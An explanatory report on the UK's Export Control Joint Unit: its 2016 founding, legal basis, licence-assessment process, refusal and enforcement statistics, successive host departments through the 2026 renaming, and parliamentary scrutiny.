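# The UK Export Control Joint Unit: its founding in 2016, structure, staffing and host departments

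## How the unit was set up in July 2016

The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) is the part of the British government that handles applications to export military equipment, and civil goods with military uses, from the United Kingdom. It opened on 18 July 2016 with officials from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO), the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and the Department for International Trade (DIT), which had been created four days earlier. The power to grant licences rests with the Secretary of State who heads the unit's host department, not with the unit. Since July 2026 the host has been the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

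### What a licence permits

A strategic export licence is a written authorisation from the Secretary of State for acts that the law otherwise forbids. Article 3 of the *Export Control Order 2008*, the main set of regulations in this field, bans exporting military goods or sending military software or technology abroad electronically. Article 4 bans exporting certain dual-use items, meaning items "usable for both civil and military purposes", to particular destinations.

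The ban covers technology as well as physical goods. "Technology" means information that somebody could use to develop, make or operate goods, such as blueprints and manuals. An engineer who describes a controlled design to a foreign customer over the telephone has transferred technology. Besides the Order, a European Union regulation with its own list of dual-use items applied directly in Britain in 2016, according to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2015* (2016). Exporters also needed a licence for unlisted items if they knew or suspected that the buyer wanted them for weapons of mass destruction.

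Behind the Order stands the *Export Control Act 2002*, which allows the Secretary of State to control exports of goods, transfers of technology, technical assistance overseas, and the buying, selling and moving of controlled goods. Military equipment and dual-use goods come under these powers by different routes. Ministers may control military equipment simply because of what it is. For most other goods they need a reason, and the Act has a table of acceptable ones:

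- harm to the security of the UK or a friendly state, or to members of their armed forces
- harm to peace or stability in any region or country
- help for anyone developing, producing or using weapons of mass destruction
- breaches of international law and human rights, including internal repression
- terrorism and serious crime

Ministers may impose controls if the export or use of the goods could lead to one of these, directly or indirectly. They may also impose controls to meet the country's international obligations, and may control goods outside all these categories for up to twelve months. Orders under the Act can carry prison sentences of up to ten years.

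Parliament passed the Act in July 2002, six years after Lord Scott's inquiry into exports of defence and dual-use equipment to Iraq exposed failings in the old system. Before the Act, ministers relied on export powers from a 1939 defence statute. The Act requires them to publish guidance on the principles behind licensing decisions and to report to Parliament every year.

The Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department. In British law that phrase covers any of the Secretaries of State, so a Prime Minister can move export licensing from one to another without asking Parliament to amend the Act.

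### ECO and its advisers

Until July 2016, the minister responsible for export licensing was the Secretary of State for Business, Innovation and Skills (BIS). The officials who ran licensing for the minister formed the Export Control Organisation (ECO), based at 1 Victoria Street in Westminster. *Export Control Reforms*, a set of ECO conference slides from September 2015, put its staff at 79. They handled more than 15,000 applications a year for Standard Individual Export Licences (SIELs), the most common type, which cover stated goods for a named recipient. About 10,000 people used SPIRE, the online application system, and ECO put the approval rate for all licences at 99%.

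ECO took the decisions in the BIS Secretary's name, on advice from the FCO, the MOD and the Department for International Development. The FCO and MOD licensing teams assessed applications from inside their own departments. In its annual report for 2015, the UK Government counted nine departments and agencies in a "single export licensing and enforcement community" that included customs officers, border staff and prosecutors.

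ECO's slides record some of exporters' complaints about this system. The technology trade body techUK had found that getting a licence for certain bespoke electronic components could take far longer than making them. It also considered official advice on how to classify products unclear. ECO was considering making fewer requests to exporters for further information, simplifying the paperwork required from end users, using open licences more widely, offering an early guidance service, and restoring a classification advice service that it had suspended in 2014 for lack of resources. These remedies did not include a merger with the FCO and MOD teams, but the merger was government policy two months later, which suggests that the idea came from the centre of government and not from ECO's own reform programme.

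### The 2015 defence review

The UK Government (2015) announced the merger in its *National Security Strategy and Strategic Defence and Security Review*, a five-year plan for defence, diplomacy and intelligence published that November. The export unit has one line in the final chapter, in a list of "Joint Units" planned for 2016. Ministers wanted these teams to "remove duplication, consolidate national security expertise" and put that expertise to "the most efficient use" across departments. They cited two existing cross-government teams as precedents, the Stabilisation Unit and the International Energy Unit.

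The list has six units, each with a host:

| Planned joint unit | Host |
|---|---|
| Euro-Atlantic security policy | FCO |
| International counter-terrorism strategy | Home Office |
| Arms control and counter-proliferation | MOD |
| Export controls | BIS |
| Gulf strategy | Cabinet Office |
| UN peacekeeping | FCO |

A seventh entry promised a single provider of security vetting.

These units appear under one heading, but their purposes differ. The arms control centre was to bring policy-making from three departments into one place, and the peacekeeping unit was to formulate policy. For export controls, the government promised only "coordinated cross-government operation", a modest aim that fits the legal position, in which one minister decides and the others advise.

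A week or so later, lawyers at the firm Dechert gave more detail in *Reforms in the UK Export Control Organisation (ECO)* (2015). They wrote that the unit would combine ECO's staff with the casework teams of the FCO and the MOD, and would report jointly to the Business, Defence and Foreign Secretaries. They understood that saving money was not a motive. They expected a single point of contact for companies, MPs and campaign groups, but little change to the controls themselves in the short term. They were right about the staff and the controls. The joint reporting line did not come about in that form, since officials in the unit continued to answer to their own departments' ministers.

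### July 2016

On 7 July 2016 four ministers, including the Business Secretary, Sajid Javid, signed a foreword to the annual report for 2015 stating that BIS would host the new unit. Six days later Theresa May became Prime Minister and reorganised Whitehall, abolishing BIS and ending that plan. The National Audit Office's *A Short Guide to the Department for International Trade* (2017) describes the July 2016 reorganisation as an immediate response to the referendum of 23 June, in which voters chose to leave the European Union.

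Liam Fox became the first Secretary of State for International Trade on 13 July, the date of the press release *New ministerial appointment July 2016* (2016). DIT was created the next day and took in ECO immediately, according to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2016* (2017). The joint unit opened on Monday 18 July. That day, May explained the reorganisation to Parliament in a written statement, which appears in Hansard's *Machinery of Government Changes* (2016). BIS's trade functions went to DIT, its higher education and skills functions went to the Department for Education, and the rest of it merged with the energy department to form the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). The House of Commons ordered the printing of the 2015 annual report on 21 July. In that report the unit was still planned for BIS, although it had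 opened elsewhere three days earlier.

ECJU was set up as a result of a defence review, and the department that first hosted it was created because of a referendum. May's statement does not mention export licensing, which moved with the rest of the trade work.

May gave DIT, the unit's new host department, "overall responsibility for promoting British trade across the world" and moved UK Trade and Investment into it. UK Trade and Investment included the Defence and Security Organisation, which helps British arms companies find customers. Licensing officials and export promoters now worked for the same Secretary of State. While still in BIS, ECO had shared platforms with the Defence and Security Organisation at events for small firms, and ECJU continued to do so.

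### The order that followed

On 28 July, ten days after the change, the government told exporters in *Notice to exporters 2016/20* (2016) that the Secretary of State for International Trade was now responsible for licensing.

The Prime Minister reassigned export licensing from BIS to DIT in July 2016, as the wording of the 2002 Act allowed, before any order transferring the power had appeared. The relevant order, whose title begins *The Secretaries of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy* (2016), dates from 12 October and came into force on 9 November. Its text suggests that it did not itself move export licensing to DIT. Article 6 transfers functions from the old Business Secretary to the new one at BEIS. Article 9, on trade, is "supplementary" and concerns functions that had "been entrusted" to the International Trade Secretary before the order was made.

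The order made the International Trade Secretary a corporation sole, an office that the law treats as a person so that it can hold property and enter contracts regardless of who occupies it. Until then, DIT was still a joint department of the FCO and BEIS for accounting purposes, according to a government answer to an MP that the website Parallel Parliament reproduces.

Article 9 also treated past acts of the BIS Secretary as if the International Trade Secretary had done them, and allowed court proceedings to continue against the new minister. This was useful in export control because the High Court had given the Campaign Against Arms Trade permission in June 2016 to challenge the government's licensing of arms for Saudi Arabia, and BIS no longer existed when the court heard the case in February 2017.

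In *Notice to exporters 2016/23* (2016), published the day after the order was made, officials assured companies that licences with the BIS logo were still valid and gave them new web addresses for SPIRE. The order's only direct change to export control law was to replace BIS's name with DIT's in three articles of the 2008 Order. The government's annual report for 2016 records no amendments to the 2008 Order that year, apparently because the government thought this change too minor to count.

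### What changed and what stayed the same

The fullest account of the practical effects is the text of the July notice, which International Trade Compliance Update, a website on trade law, summarised for its readers. Set beside the annual reports and ECO's slides, it gives this picture:

| | Before July 2016 | From 18 July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Host department | BIS | DIT |
| Minister who grants or refuses licences | Business Secretary | International Trade Secretary |
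| Where ECO's staff work | 1 Victoria Street | 1 Victoria Street |
| Where the FCO and MOD licensing teams work | Their own departments | 1 Victoria Street |
| Licensing authority | ECO | ECO |
| Online system | SPIRE | SPIRE |
| Minister who decides on Form 680 approvals | Defence Secretary | Defence Secretary |

ECO's staff changed departments but stayed in their building, where colleagues from the FCO and the MOD joined them. Officials kept their old titles and email addresses for the time being.

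Form 680 is the only approval in the system that the host department never controlled. A company needs it before releasing equipment or information classified Official-Sensitive or above to a foreign end user, including showing it to a possible customer during a marketing campaign. The Defence Secretary makes the decision because the approval protects British secrets. The MOD officials who manage the process moved into the joint unit with their work, but the International Trade Secretary gained no say over the outcome.

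### ECO inside ECJU

The arrangement left two names, ECJU and ECO, in use for what looked from outside like one organisation. In April 2017 an MP asked DIT to list ECJU's responsibilities and explain how it related to ECO. The trade minister, Mark Garnier, replied that ECJU "co-locates" ECO with the licensing teams of the MOD and the FCO (Garnier 2017, in *Export Control Organisation*). ECO remained the regulator for military and dual-use exports, and the International Trade Secretary was responsible for granting or refusing licences. The MOD and the FCO advised on specific aspects of the criteria for judging applications, and the MOD team ran the Form 680 process.

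When asked what the unit was responsible for, Garnier listed only tasks that belonged to one of the component teams or to a minister. On this account, ECJU in its first year was a shared office with a shared purpose, and ECO was the part with regulatory authority. The government was not entirely consistent about this. Ministers wrote in the foreword to the annual report for 2016 that "ECJU now processes all export licence applications", but the instructions to exporters in an annex to the same report were still to apply to ECO.

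## What happens to a licence application inside the unit

Suppose a British company has agreed to sell an etching machine, which cuts circuit patterns into silicon wafers, to a chipmaker in Malaysia that also has a factory in China. The sale is invented, but the steps in the licence application come from the flow chart for Standard Individual Export Licences (SIELs) in the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026).

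The company applies online. It names the buyer, explains what the buyer will do with the machine, and attaches technical specifications detailed enough for ECJU's experts to compare with the control lists. A SIEL for a permanent export usually lasts two years or until the company has shipped the stated quantity, whichever comes first.

### Before the advisers see it

Officials in the host department first triage the application. The Licensing Intelligence Team then carries out "additional checks", which the annual report does not describe further.

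Next, the Technical Assessment Unit works out whether the machine is on a control list by checking its rating, which is the code of the list entry it matches. In 2025 nearly a fifth of SIEL applications (2,865 of about 15,000) turned out not to need a licence.

An unlisted machine can still need a licence because of how it might be used. One "end-use" control covers items for weapons of mass destruction, and another covers items intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo. In May 2022 the government widened the military end-use control and extended it to China. If the etching machine were unlisted, that control would apply only if officials thought the machine would end up in military use in China, for example through the buyer's other factory.

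The application then reaches the Licensing Unit, whose staff review it and send it to the advisers. Officials can ask the company for more information, and can stop the case if the company does not reply. Exporters withdrew, or ECJU stopped, 1,226 SIEL applications in 2025.

The Export Control Joint Unit's job advertisement *Deputy Head of Licensing Unit* describes the Licensing Unit's hierarchy. The head is a Grade 7, a middle-management rank in the civil service, and has three deputies on salaries from £42,391 to £50,282. Each deputy manages a small team of Licensing Managers, who each manage a small team of Licensing Officers. The deputies must make sure their teams take particular care with difficult and sensitive cases, and they chase other departments when applications are held up. Candidates must already know export controls. A background in science or engineering counts only as a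 tiebreaker, presumably because the Technical Assessment Unit handles the technical questions.

### The Criteria and the advisers

The advisers assess the application against the eight Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, which the government announced to Parliament in December 2021 as guidance under the 2002 Act. In short, they cover:

1. the UK's international obligations, including sanctions, arms embargoes and arms control treaties
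2. human rights in the destination country, and its respect for international humanitarian law (the law of war)
3. peace and security inside that country
4. peace and security more widely, including in its region
5. the national security of the UK and its allies
6. the buyer country's behaviour, including its attitude to terrorism and its respect for international law
7. the risk that somebody will divert the items to an undesirable user or use
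8. whether the purchase would seriously harm the recipient country's economy or development

Some Criteria are stricter than others. Under Criterion 2, the government "will not grant a licence" if it finds a clear risk that the items might be used for internal repression or a serious violation of humanitarian law. Criteria 3 and 4 also forbid a licence where there is a clear risk, but officials must first weigh the good the items might do for peace and security against the harm. Under Criteria 5, 7 and 8, the government only has to take the risks into account. In exceptional circumstances, ministers can also refuse a licence for reasons outside the Criteria if the export could seriously damage the UK's international relations.

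The Export Control Joint Unit's *About us* page names two principal advisers, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) and the Ministry of Defence. The FCDO team considers sanctions and treaty obligations, internal repression, humanitarian law, regional peace, terrorism and organised crime. It also applies the economic test in Criterion 8, but only to countries on the World Bank's list of poorer states eligible for its development lending. Malaysia is not on that list. For detail on a country or buyer, the team consults the FCDO's policy desks and embassies, credible press reports and information from campaign groups.

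The MOD team asks whether anyone could use the export against British or allied forces, and whether it would expose classified material or weaken a military advantage. It consults security and intelligence specialists and the people responsible for protecting the armed forces' capability.

The FCDO and the MOD lead jointly on diversion, which is probably the main issue for the etching machine. Under Criterion 7 they would consider how well Malaysia enforces its export controls, whether the chipmaker might send the machine on to its Chinese factory, and whether anyone there might copy it.

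Two other bodies advise on particular goods: the National Cyber Security Centre on sensitive communications and computer technology, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero on chemical and nuclear items. The department also makes sure that any documents required from other governments are in place before it gives its recommendation. An application to export an etching machine would probably not need advice from either body.

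### When departments disagree

If one of the advisers recommends refusal, the host department meets the advisers before the decision. Edward Bell, then head of the unit, told MPs in the Committees on Arms Export Controls' *Oral evidence* (2018) that departments discussed disputed cases at a weekly case conference to try to reach a position they could all accept. If they failed, officials at DIT, then the host, referred the case to their ministers for a final decision.

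Besides disagreement, Bell gave worsening security in the destination country as a reason for referral. Bell, who had written the policy, said there were about six thresholds for sending a case to ministers but could not remember them all. A Foreign Office official told the MPs that it was hard to give general guidance on which cases his department referred to ministers.

Bell said that around 100 applications a year were referred to ministers, but he had last checked in 2015 or 2016, so his figure may reflect the old system more than the joint unit. By his count, ministers saw fewer than one in a hundred of the more than 15,000 SIEL applications made each year at that time. Sir Alan Duncan, a Foreign Office minister, said that such cases had hardly ever reached him, because they went to the minister responsible for the region and few came from his.

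At the same hearing, the Labour MP Lloyd Russell-Moyle asked whether the final say of one department made "a mockery" of the joint unit. He said DIT could always overrule the other Secretaries of State, "potentially putting profit before national security". Graham Stuart, a DIT minister, replied that the unit was joint because it contained advisory departments as well as the responsible one, and that DIT took the Criteria seriously. Duncan thought the question rested on a misunderstanding. He said the idea of overruling did not really apply because officials measured each proposal against the Criteria, which was "not a matter of decision" but "a matter of measurement".

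The committee's chair, Graham Jones, then asked what would happen if two or three departments disagreed with the International Trade Secretary. Stuart answered that ministers would weigh the evidence and the differing views, but that an accountable system needed a clear decision-maker, who was ultimately the Secretary of State at DIT.

The two ministers' answers are hard to reconcile. Stuart said who makes the decision, while Duncan described a process with no decision in it. Stuart was closer to the law, which gives the power to one Secretary of State and makes the others advisers. Duncan had a point, because the Criteria limit what ministers can do, and campaigners can ask a court whether ministers applied them properly, as the Campaign Against Arms Trade did over Saudi Arabia. But somebody still has to judge whether a risk is "clear". When Jones asked how much of the process was arithmetic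 and how much was judgement, Stuart found it "a difficult question to answer". Duncan pointed to an EU guide on interpreting Criterion 2, which he said provided a method for making "judgments".

Russell-Moyle was right about where the power lay, but he gave no example of DIT overruling another department. He did raise correspondence from the Saudi case, but it concerned an official and ministers, not two departments. He said Bell had written in it that his gut feeling was to suspend arms exports, and he asked how often ministers overturned Bell's gut feeling. Bell replied that his gut was not relevant to licensing decisions.

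### Refusals and appeals

If the Secretary of State grants the licence, the company receives a digital copy and can ship the machine. In 2025 about 95% of the SIEL applications that ended in a licence or a refusal were granted. The Export Control Organisation's figure ten years earlier was 99%, but it covered all types of licence, so the two may not be strictly comparable.

The government refused 508 applications for standard individual licences in 2025, down from 611 in 2024. All but seven were SIEL applications, and the rest were for the equivalent licence for brokers who arrange deals between foreign countries. Officials often give more than one reason for a refusal, so these figures add up to more than 508:

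| Main reasons for refusal | Times cited in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Diversion to an undesirable user or use (Criterion 7) | 437 |
| Military end-use control on unlisted items | 194 |
| National security of the UK and its allies (Criterion 5) | 113 |
| Arms embargoes (Criterion 1) | 74 |
| Peace and security (Criterion 4) | 45 |
| Repression or humanitarian law (Criterion 2) | 35 |
| Weapons of mass destruction control on unlisted items | 34 |

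Officials cited Criterion 7, which covers diversion, in 86% of refusals. They cited Criterion 2, the subject of most public argument about British arms exports, in only 7%. Criterion 7 has no "clear risk" test and only requires ministers to take a list of risks into account, so most refusals involve the kind of judgement that Duncan played down.

The etching company could appeal against a refusal. A senior official who had no part in the original decision would look at the case afresh, including any new information. ECJU decided 91 appeals in 2025 and overturned four refusals, about 4%, compared with 7% in 2024 and 8% in 2023, although the numbers are small. Companies cannot formally appeal when the unit rejects an application for an open licence, which covers repeated shipments, because they can still apply for a SIEL for the same goods.

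The government can also withdraw a licence later. In 2025 it revoked four SIELs after Rwandan forces advanced into the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo.

### Checks on licence holders

The unit's Compliance Inspectorate visits companies to check whether they are keeping to the terms of their licences. It concentrates on holders of open licences, brokers, and companies that send software or technology electronically under individual licences. The etching company would not normally get an inspection if it only shipped a machine, but it could expect one if its SIEL also covered emailing controlled designs to Malaysia.

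Inspectors made 383 checks in 2025, up from 270 in 2024 but fewer than the 574 audits in 2016 and 549 in 2017 that Stuart reported to the MPs in 2018. Of the routine checks in 2025, 37% found a company fully compliant and 18% found it non-compliant, meaning it had made significant errors such as using the wrong licence or shipping to a country the licence did not cover. The inspectorate sent 66 warning letters, and two exporters had a licence suspended for repeated breaches.

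These inspections cover the exporter, not what the foreign buyer does with the goods. Ann Clwyd, another MP at the 2018 hearing, asked why Britain did not monitor end use when, as she understood it, the United States and Germany did. Stuart replied that inspectors would need the other country's permission, which would make unannounced visits very difficult, and that a thorough assessment before granting the licence worked better. Under that approach, nobody from ECJU would visit the Malaysian factory to check that the machine was still there, so ECJU relies heavily on the advisers' judgement about the risk of diversion.

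HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax and customs authority, enforces export controls but does not advise on applications. The Compliance Inspectorate reports every case of non-compliance to HMRC, and companies can also report their own mistakes. HMRC works with Border Force to stop illegal exports, and in 2025 they seized strategic goods 172 times. In another 77 cases, they stopped unlisted items because of suspected military use or use in weapons of mass destruction.

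Most breaches do not reach court. In 2025 HMRC sent 212 warning letters to companies that had reported themselves. It also agreed four "compound settlements", worth nearly £4.3 million in total, in which an exporter pays to avoid referral to prosecutors. Ten criminal investigations were under way during the year and four of them had led to charges, but there were no convictions. Independent prosecutors, such as the Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales, decide whether to prosecute.

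### Changing the rules

ECJU also has policy teams, which work on the rules that caseworkers apply. They recently worked with other departments, notably the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, on a review of whether the controls were keeping up with emerging technologies. In a March 2024 letter to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, the minister Nusrat Ghani (2024) said the review covered artificial intelligence, semiconductors, quantum technologies, engineering biology, advanced robotics and several other fields.

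Officials separately reviewed the first twelve months of the wider military end-use control. Exporters had given extensive feedback, and officials considered the control's effect on processing times as well as on security. The two reviews overlapped because the government was using the control to stop exports of new technologies that were not yet on any list. Ghani wrote that the government planned to add some of these items to the lists by name, which would bring Britain closer to its allies and give exporters more clarity.

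In her letter, she described the technology review as finished and said a summary and a public consultation would follow shortly. According to the UK Government, however, officials later merged the two reviews and concluded them only in the summer of 2025. A general election had brought in a new government in the meantime. The published conclusions, which the National Security Council agreed, were mild. They described the system as "agile and effective" in managing the risks of emerging technologies. They also called for closer work across government and with other countries, and for more guidance for exporters. ECJU then began a series of meetings with the businesses and research organisations that the end-use control affected most.

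The government had already updated the control lists in 2025, when it amended the 2008 Order twice. In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) told companies that new regulations would add changes agreed in international export control groups during 2025, and update the controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. The department linked the technology updates to Britain's international commitments and did not mention the review.

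The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November. They were due to come into force on 1 December 2026, "subject to parliamentary procedure", according to the 11 November update in Mr. Sanctions' repost of *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026) on a sanctions blog. They would also widen the controls on exports to Haiti and narrow those on the Central African Republic, to match changes in sanctions. Exporters using an older general authorisation for dual-use goods would have until 1 April 2027 to move to its replacement.

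If the amended list covers the etching machine, the company will need a licence even if nobody suspects a military use. Under the old list, an unlisted machine would have needed one only if the end-use controls applied.

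## From International Trade to Business and Trade, and the 2026 renaming

The Secretary of State who decides on licences like the etching company's has had three titles since ECJU opened. The first change came on 7 February 2023, when the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), told Parliament that he had created four new departments. One of them, the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), combined DIT with the business side of BEIS. Energy and science got their own departments.

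### The 2023 merger

The UK government's policy paper *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023), published the same day, describes DBT as "a single, coherent voice for business inside government". The department's priorities included boosting export volumes and promoting economic security, but the paper does not mention export licensing. As in 2016, licensing moved because the rest of the trade work did. Kemi Badenoch, the International Trade Secretary, became Business and Trade Secretary, so she was responsible for licences before and after the merger.

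The legal order, *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), dates from 4 April and came into force on 3 May. It covers any "trade function" that had belonged to the International Trade Secretary before 6 February and had since passed to the Business and Trade Secretary. This includes export licensing, so the order confirmed a move that had already happened, as the 2016 order had done.

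Article 12 transferred court cases and past decisions to the new minister, much as the 2016 order had. References to the old minister in existing documents, including licences, also covered the new one, so exporters did not have to replace their DIT licences.

BEIS had also screened foreign takeovers of sensitive British companies under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Sunak gave that job to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office. Like the export control Act of 2002, the 2021 Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State", but the Chancellor of the Duchy is not one. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2023) explains that the order therefore had to let the Chancellor use the powers alongside the Secretary of State. Export licensing needed no such clause because it passed from one Secretary of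 State to another.

Exporters saw little difference. When officials updated the contact details in the Export Control Joint Unit's online guide, *UK strategic export controls* (2023), they changed the department's name and the email address but not the building. ECJU had already moved from 1 Victoria Street to the Old Admiralty Building. The unit was still joint and kept the same advisers and Criteria.

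### The Export Control and Sanctions Directorate

Within DBT, ECJU belonged to the Export Control and Sanctions Directorate. The witness list in UK Parliament's *Export controls* (2026) names Dr Rosemary Pratt as the directorate's director in July 2026. The directorate also contains the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI), which opened in October 2024. OTSI helps businesses comply with trade sanctions, investigates breaches and imposes civil penalties. HMRC still deals with criminal cases and goods crossing the border, and a separate Treasury office handles financial sanctions.

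Trade sanctions overlap with export controls but can also ban the sale of ordinary goods that are not on any control list. ECJU used to license exports of those goods too. In her March 2024 letter, Ghani saw "a clear rationale" for bringing some sanctions licensing together with enforcement in OTSI, and said this might mean moving work out of ECJU. She made no firm commitment to the move, but promised exporters reasonable notice of any change.

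The change took two years. According to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/12* (2026), a notice to exporters, OTSI took over the licensing of sanctioned goods on 27 April 2026, except for goods under export control, which stayed with ECJU even when bound for sanctioned countries. A company therefore needs a decision from OTSI to send an ordinary but sanctioned pump to Russia, and one from ECJU if the pump is a listed dual-use item. Both applications would go through SPIRE for now.

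The two bodies still work together publicly. Mr. Sanctions' *Finally, you can now book ECJU & OTSI's October 14 Symposium* (2026) includes an official email to exporters advertising a joint conference in London, with workshops by both bodies, at £396 a head.

### The renaming of July 2026

Andy Burnham reorganised Whitehall soon after becoming Prime Minister in July 2026. Jonathan Reynolds, who had previously run DBT, became Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade on 21 July, according to the Privy Council (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office confirmed in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), that DBT would become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would cease to exist, and the renamed department would take on science and innovation. It would also receive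 the Cabinet Office's Investment Security Unit, which screens takeovers.

That last move matters most for export control. A foreign company that wants British etching technology can try to buy the machine, which export licensing covers, or the firm that makes it, which investment screening covers. In 2024 Ghani was minister for both, through separate posts in DBT and the Cabinet Office. The two units are now in the same department, although the fact sheet does not propose merging them.

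The gain from the science department is harder to judge. DSIT had been ECJU's main partner in the review of emerging technologies, and some of its specialists presumably now work for the same Secretary of State as ECJU. But responsibility for artificial intelligence strategy went to the Cabinet Office, and telecoms to the culture department. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported on 6 August that the MP Dame Chi Onwurah had written to ministers because they had still not confirmed which teams were going where. In July, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, had asked Reynolds for a full list of the new department's policy areas, teams and budgets, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote, a website that follows Parliament (*Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes*, 2026).

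Official publications since then place ECJU in the renamed department. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026), published on 27 August, calls it the ECJU "of BIST", the abbreviation that officials now use. The department's *Pre-release access to strategic export controls official statistics* lists the people who see the licensing figures early, including a Director of Export Controls and deputy directors for operations, policy, and the new licensing system, LITE. The renamed department and ECJU jointly issued the October 2026 notice on the control lists, but its contact details still gave the Department for Business and Trade, at the Old Admiralty Building. None of these publications announces a change to the unit itself.

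Other responsibilities have moved more than export licensing has. The promotion of arms exports left the host department a year before investment screening arrived:

| | January 2023 | March 2023 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licensing | DIT | DBT | DBT | DBIST |
| Promotion of arms exports | DIT | DBT | MOD | MOD |
| Screening of foreign takeovers | BEIS | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office | DBIST |

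### Promoting exports and licensing them

All three of ECJU's host departments have been responsible for increasing exports as well as controlling them. This dual role was behind Lloyd Russell-Moyle's complaint in 2018 that DIT could put profit before national security. Many licensing decisions depend on how serious a risk is, and a minister judged on export figures may, even in good faith, be more willing than a Foreign Secretary to accept a borderline risk.

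In a written answer given between 2016 and 2020, when DIT and the FCO both existed, the government told an MP that DIT's Defence and Security Organisation had 120 staff and ECJU had 96, according to Parallel Parliament. Critics can point to the promotion staff outnumbering the joint unit by a quarter, but this is weak evidence of bias because the promotion staff have no formal part in licensing decisions.

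Officials who refuse export licences work in a directorate that also aims to increase exports. In its advertisement for a deputy head of licensing, the Export Control Joint Unit said its directorate helps organisations to "export securely and further the Government's growth mission" while protecting national security. Defence was among the sectors whose exports the directorate supported. The unit's new host, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026), similarly describes its job as helping businesses to "invest, innovate, export and grow".

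The government answers that the Criteria bind every decision, whichever department makes it. This is convincing where the Criteria forbid a licence outright, but less so on diversion, where ministers have more discretion and the main protection is advice from the FCDO and the MOD, whose officials report to other ministers.

The refusal figures partly support the government's position. ECJU and its predecessor refused an average of 304 SIELs a year between 2008 and 2024, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but refusals reached at least 500 in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, so DBT was evidently willing to turn business away. However, officials attributed much of the increase to the tougher military end-use control, which the government extended to China before DBT existed. The totals also cannot show whether another department would have refused more.

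In June 2025 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer (2025), announced in *Machinery of Government* that responsibility for promoting defence exports would move to the MOD on 31 July. He wanted a "single defence exports offer" more closely connected to the MOD's own buying and its work abroad, and did not mention a conflict of interest. Ministerial responsibility moved on time, but that September the defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) told an MP in *UK Defence and Security Exports* that the detailed work would continue into the first half of 2026.

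Critics might welcome the move because it separated promoting arms exports from making the final decision on licences. But one of the two principal advisers on those licences now has an interest in selling arms, so part of the conflict of interest has moved from the decision-maker to an adviser.

DBT also kept responsibility for promoting security and cyber exports. In 2025 the biggest category of goods on permanent SIELs was equipment and software for information security, such as encryption, with 1,089 licences. The biggest military category, aircraft and their components, had 678. DBT, as ECJU's host department, was therefore still responsible for promoting some of the kinds of products that ECJU licenses most often.

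The 2023 memorandum gives conflicts of interest as one reason for sharing investment screening powers between ministers. If the Chancellor of the Duchy had a conflict, another senior minister could decide the case. The 2002 Act would allow a similar arrangement for export licences, and would also let a Prime Minister give licensing to a department with no interest in promoting exports.

### Scrutiny in Parliament

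The 2023 merger also disrupted MPs' oversight of ECJU. Four Commons committees, covering defence, foreign affairs, development and trade, had examined export licensing together as the Committees on Arms Export Controls. Their remit matched the joint unit's structure fairly well, since their members followed the advisory departments as well as the host. In October 2022 they praised ECJU's hard work but were "troubled" by evidence that it lacked resources and technical knowledge, according to the announcement of their report, *Developments in UK Strategic Export Controls* (2022).

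DIT's abolition left the trade committee without a department to scrutinise. By March 2024 Ghani was calling the Business and Trade Committee the "lead Parliamentary scrutiny committee" for arms export controls and sanctions. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, had criticised the plan to disband the joint committees as a cut in oversight. It pointed out that ECJU's workload had reached a record high, with refusals up from 40 in the first quarter of 2020 to 186 in the first quarter of 2023.

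The new committee inherited a government promise of updates on LITE every six months, and asked for an internal audit report on ECJU's reform programme. Ghani summarised the auditors' conclusions but did not offer the report itself, which she considered out of date.

The committee later gave the work to a Sub-Committee on Economic Security, Arms and Export Controls, also under Byrne. The sub-committee covers both arms export licences and investment screening, according to Beyond the Vote's *Business and Trade Sub-Committee on Economic Security, Arms and Export Controls*. MPs were therefore examining the two together before Burnham put them in one department.

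Much of the sub-committee's work has focused on what happens to goods after ECJU grants a licence, the question Ann Clwyd raised in 2018. In September 2025 it began examining 55 active licences for exports to the Israeli government, worth £128 million. According to Beyond the Vote's *Arms exports to Israel* (2025), the sub-committee wanted to know whether anyone monitored the goods after export and enforced limits on re-export. It has also taken up individual cases. The Business and Trade Sub-Committee on Economic Security, Arms and Export Controls' *Letter to the Minister of State for Trade* (2026) concerned one licence, for the machinery maker Cygnet Texkimp.

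In a June 2026 letter, the sub-committee asked whether the government was looking for ways to track actual arms deliveries. ECJU's figures record what companies have permission to export, which can be far more than they ship. The letter also covered ECJU's and HMRC's databases and the alleged diversion of drone parts, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Minister of State for Trade relating to arms exports* (2026).

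The trade minister, Sir Chris Bryant, replied that ECJU was working with HMRC to make data on the use of licences easier to obtain. He also said the delay in publishing licensing figures had fallen from eight and a half months in 2024 to four months, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Trade relating to export licensing* (2026). The next figures, for January to March 2026, appeared on 27 August, nearly five months after the quarter ended.

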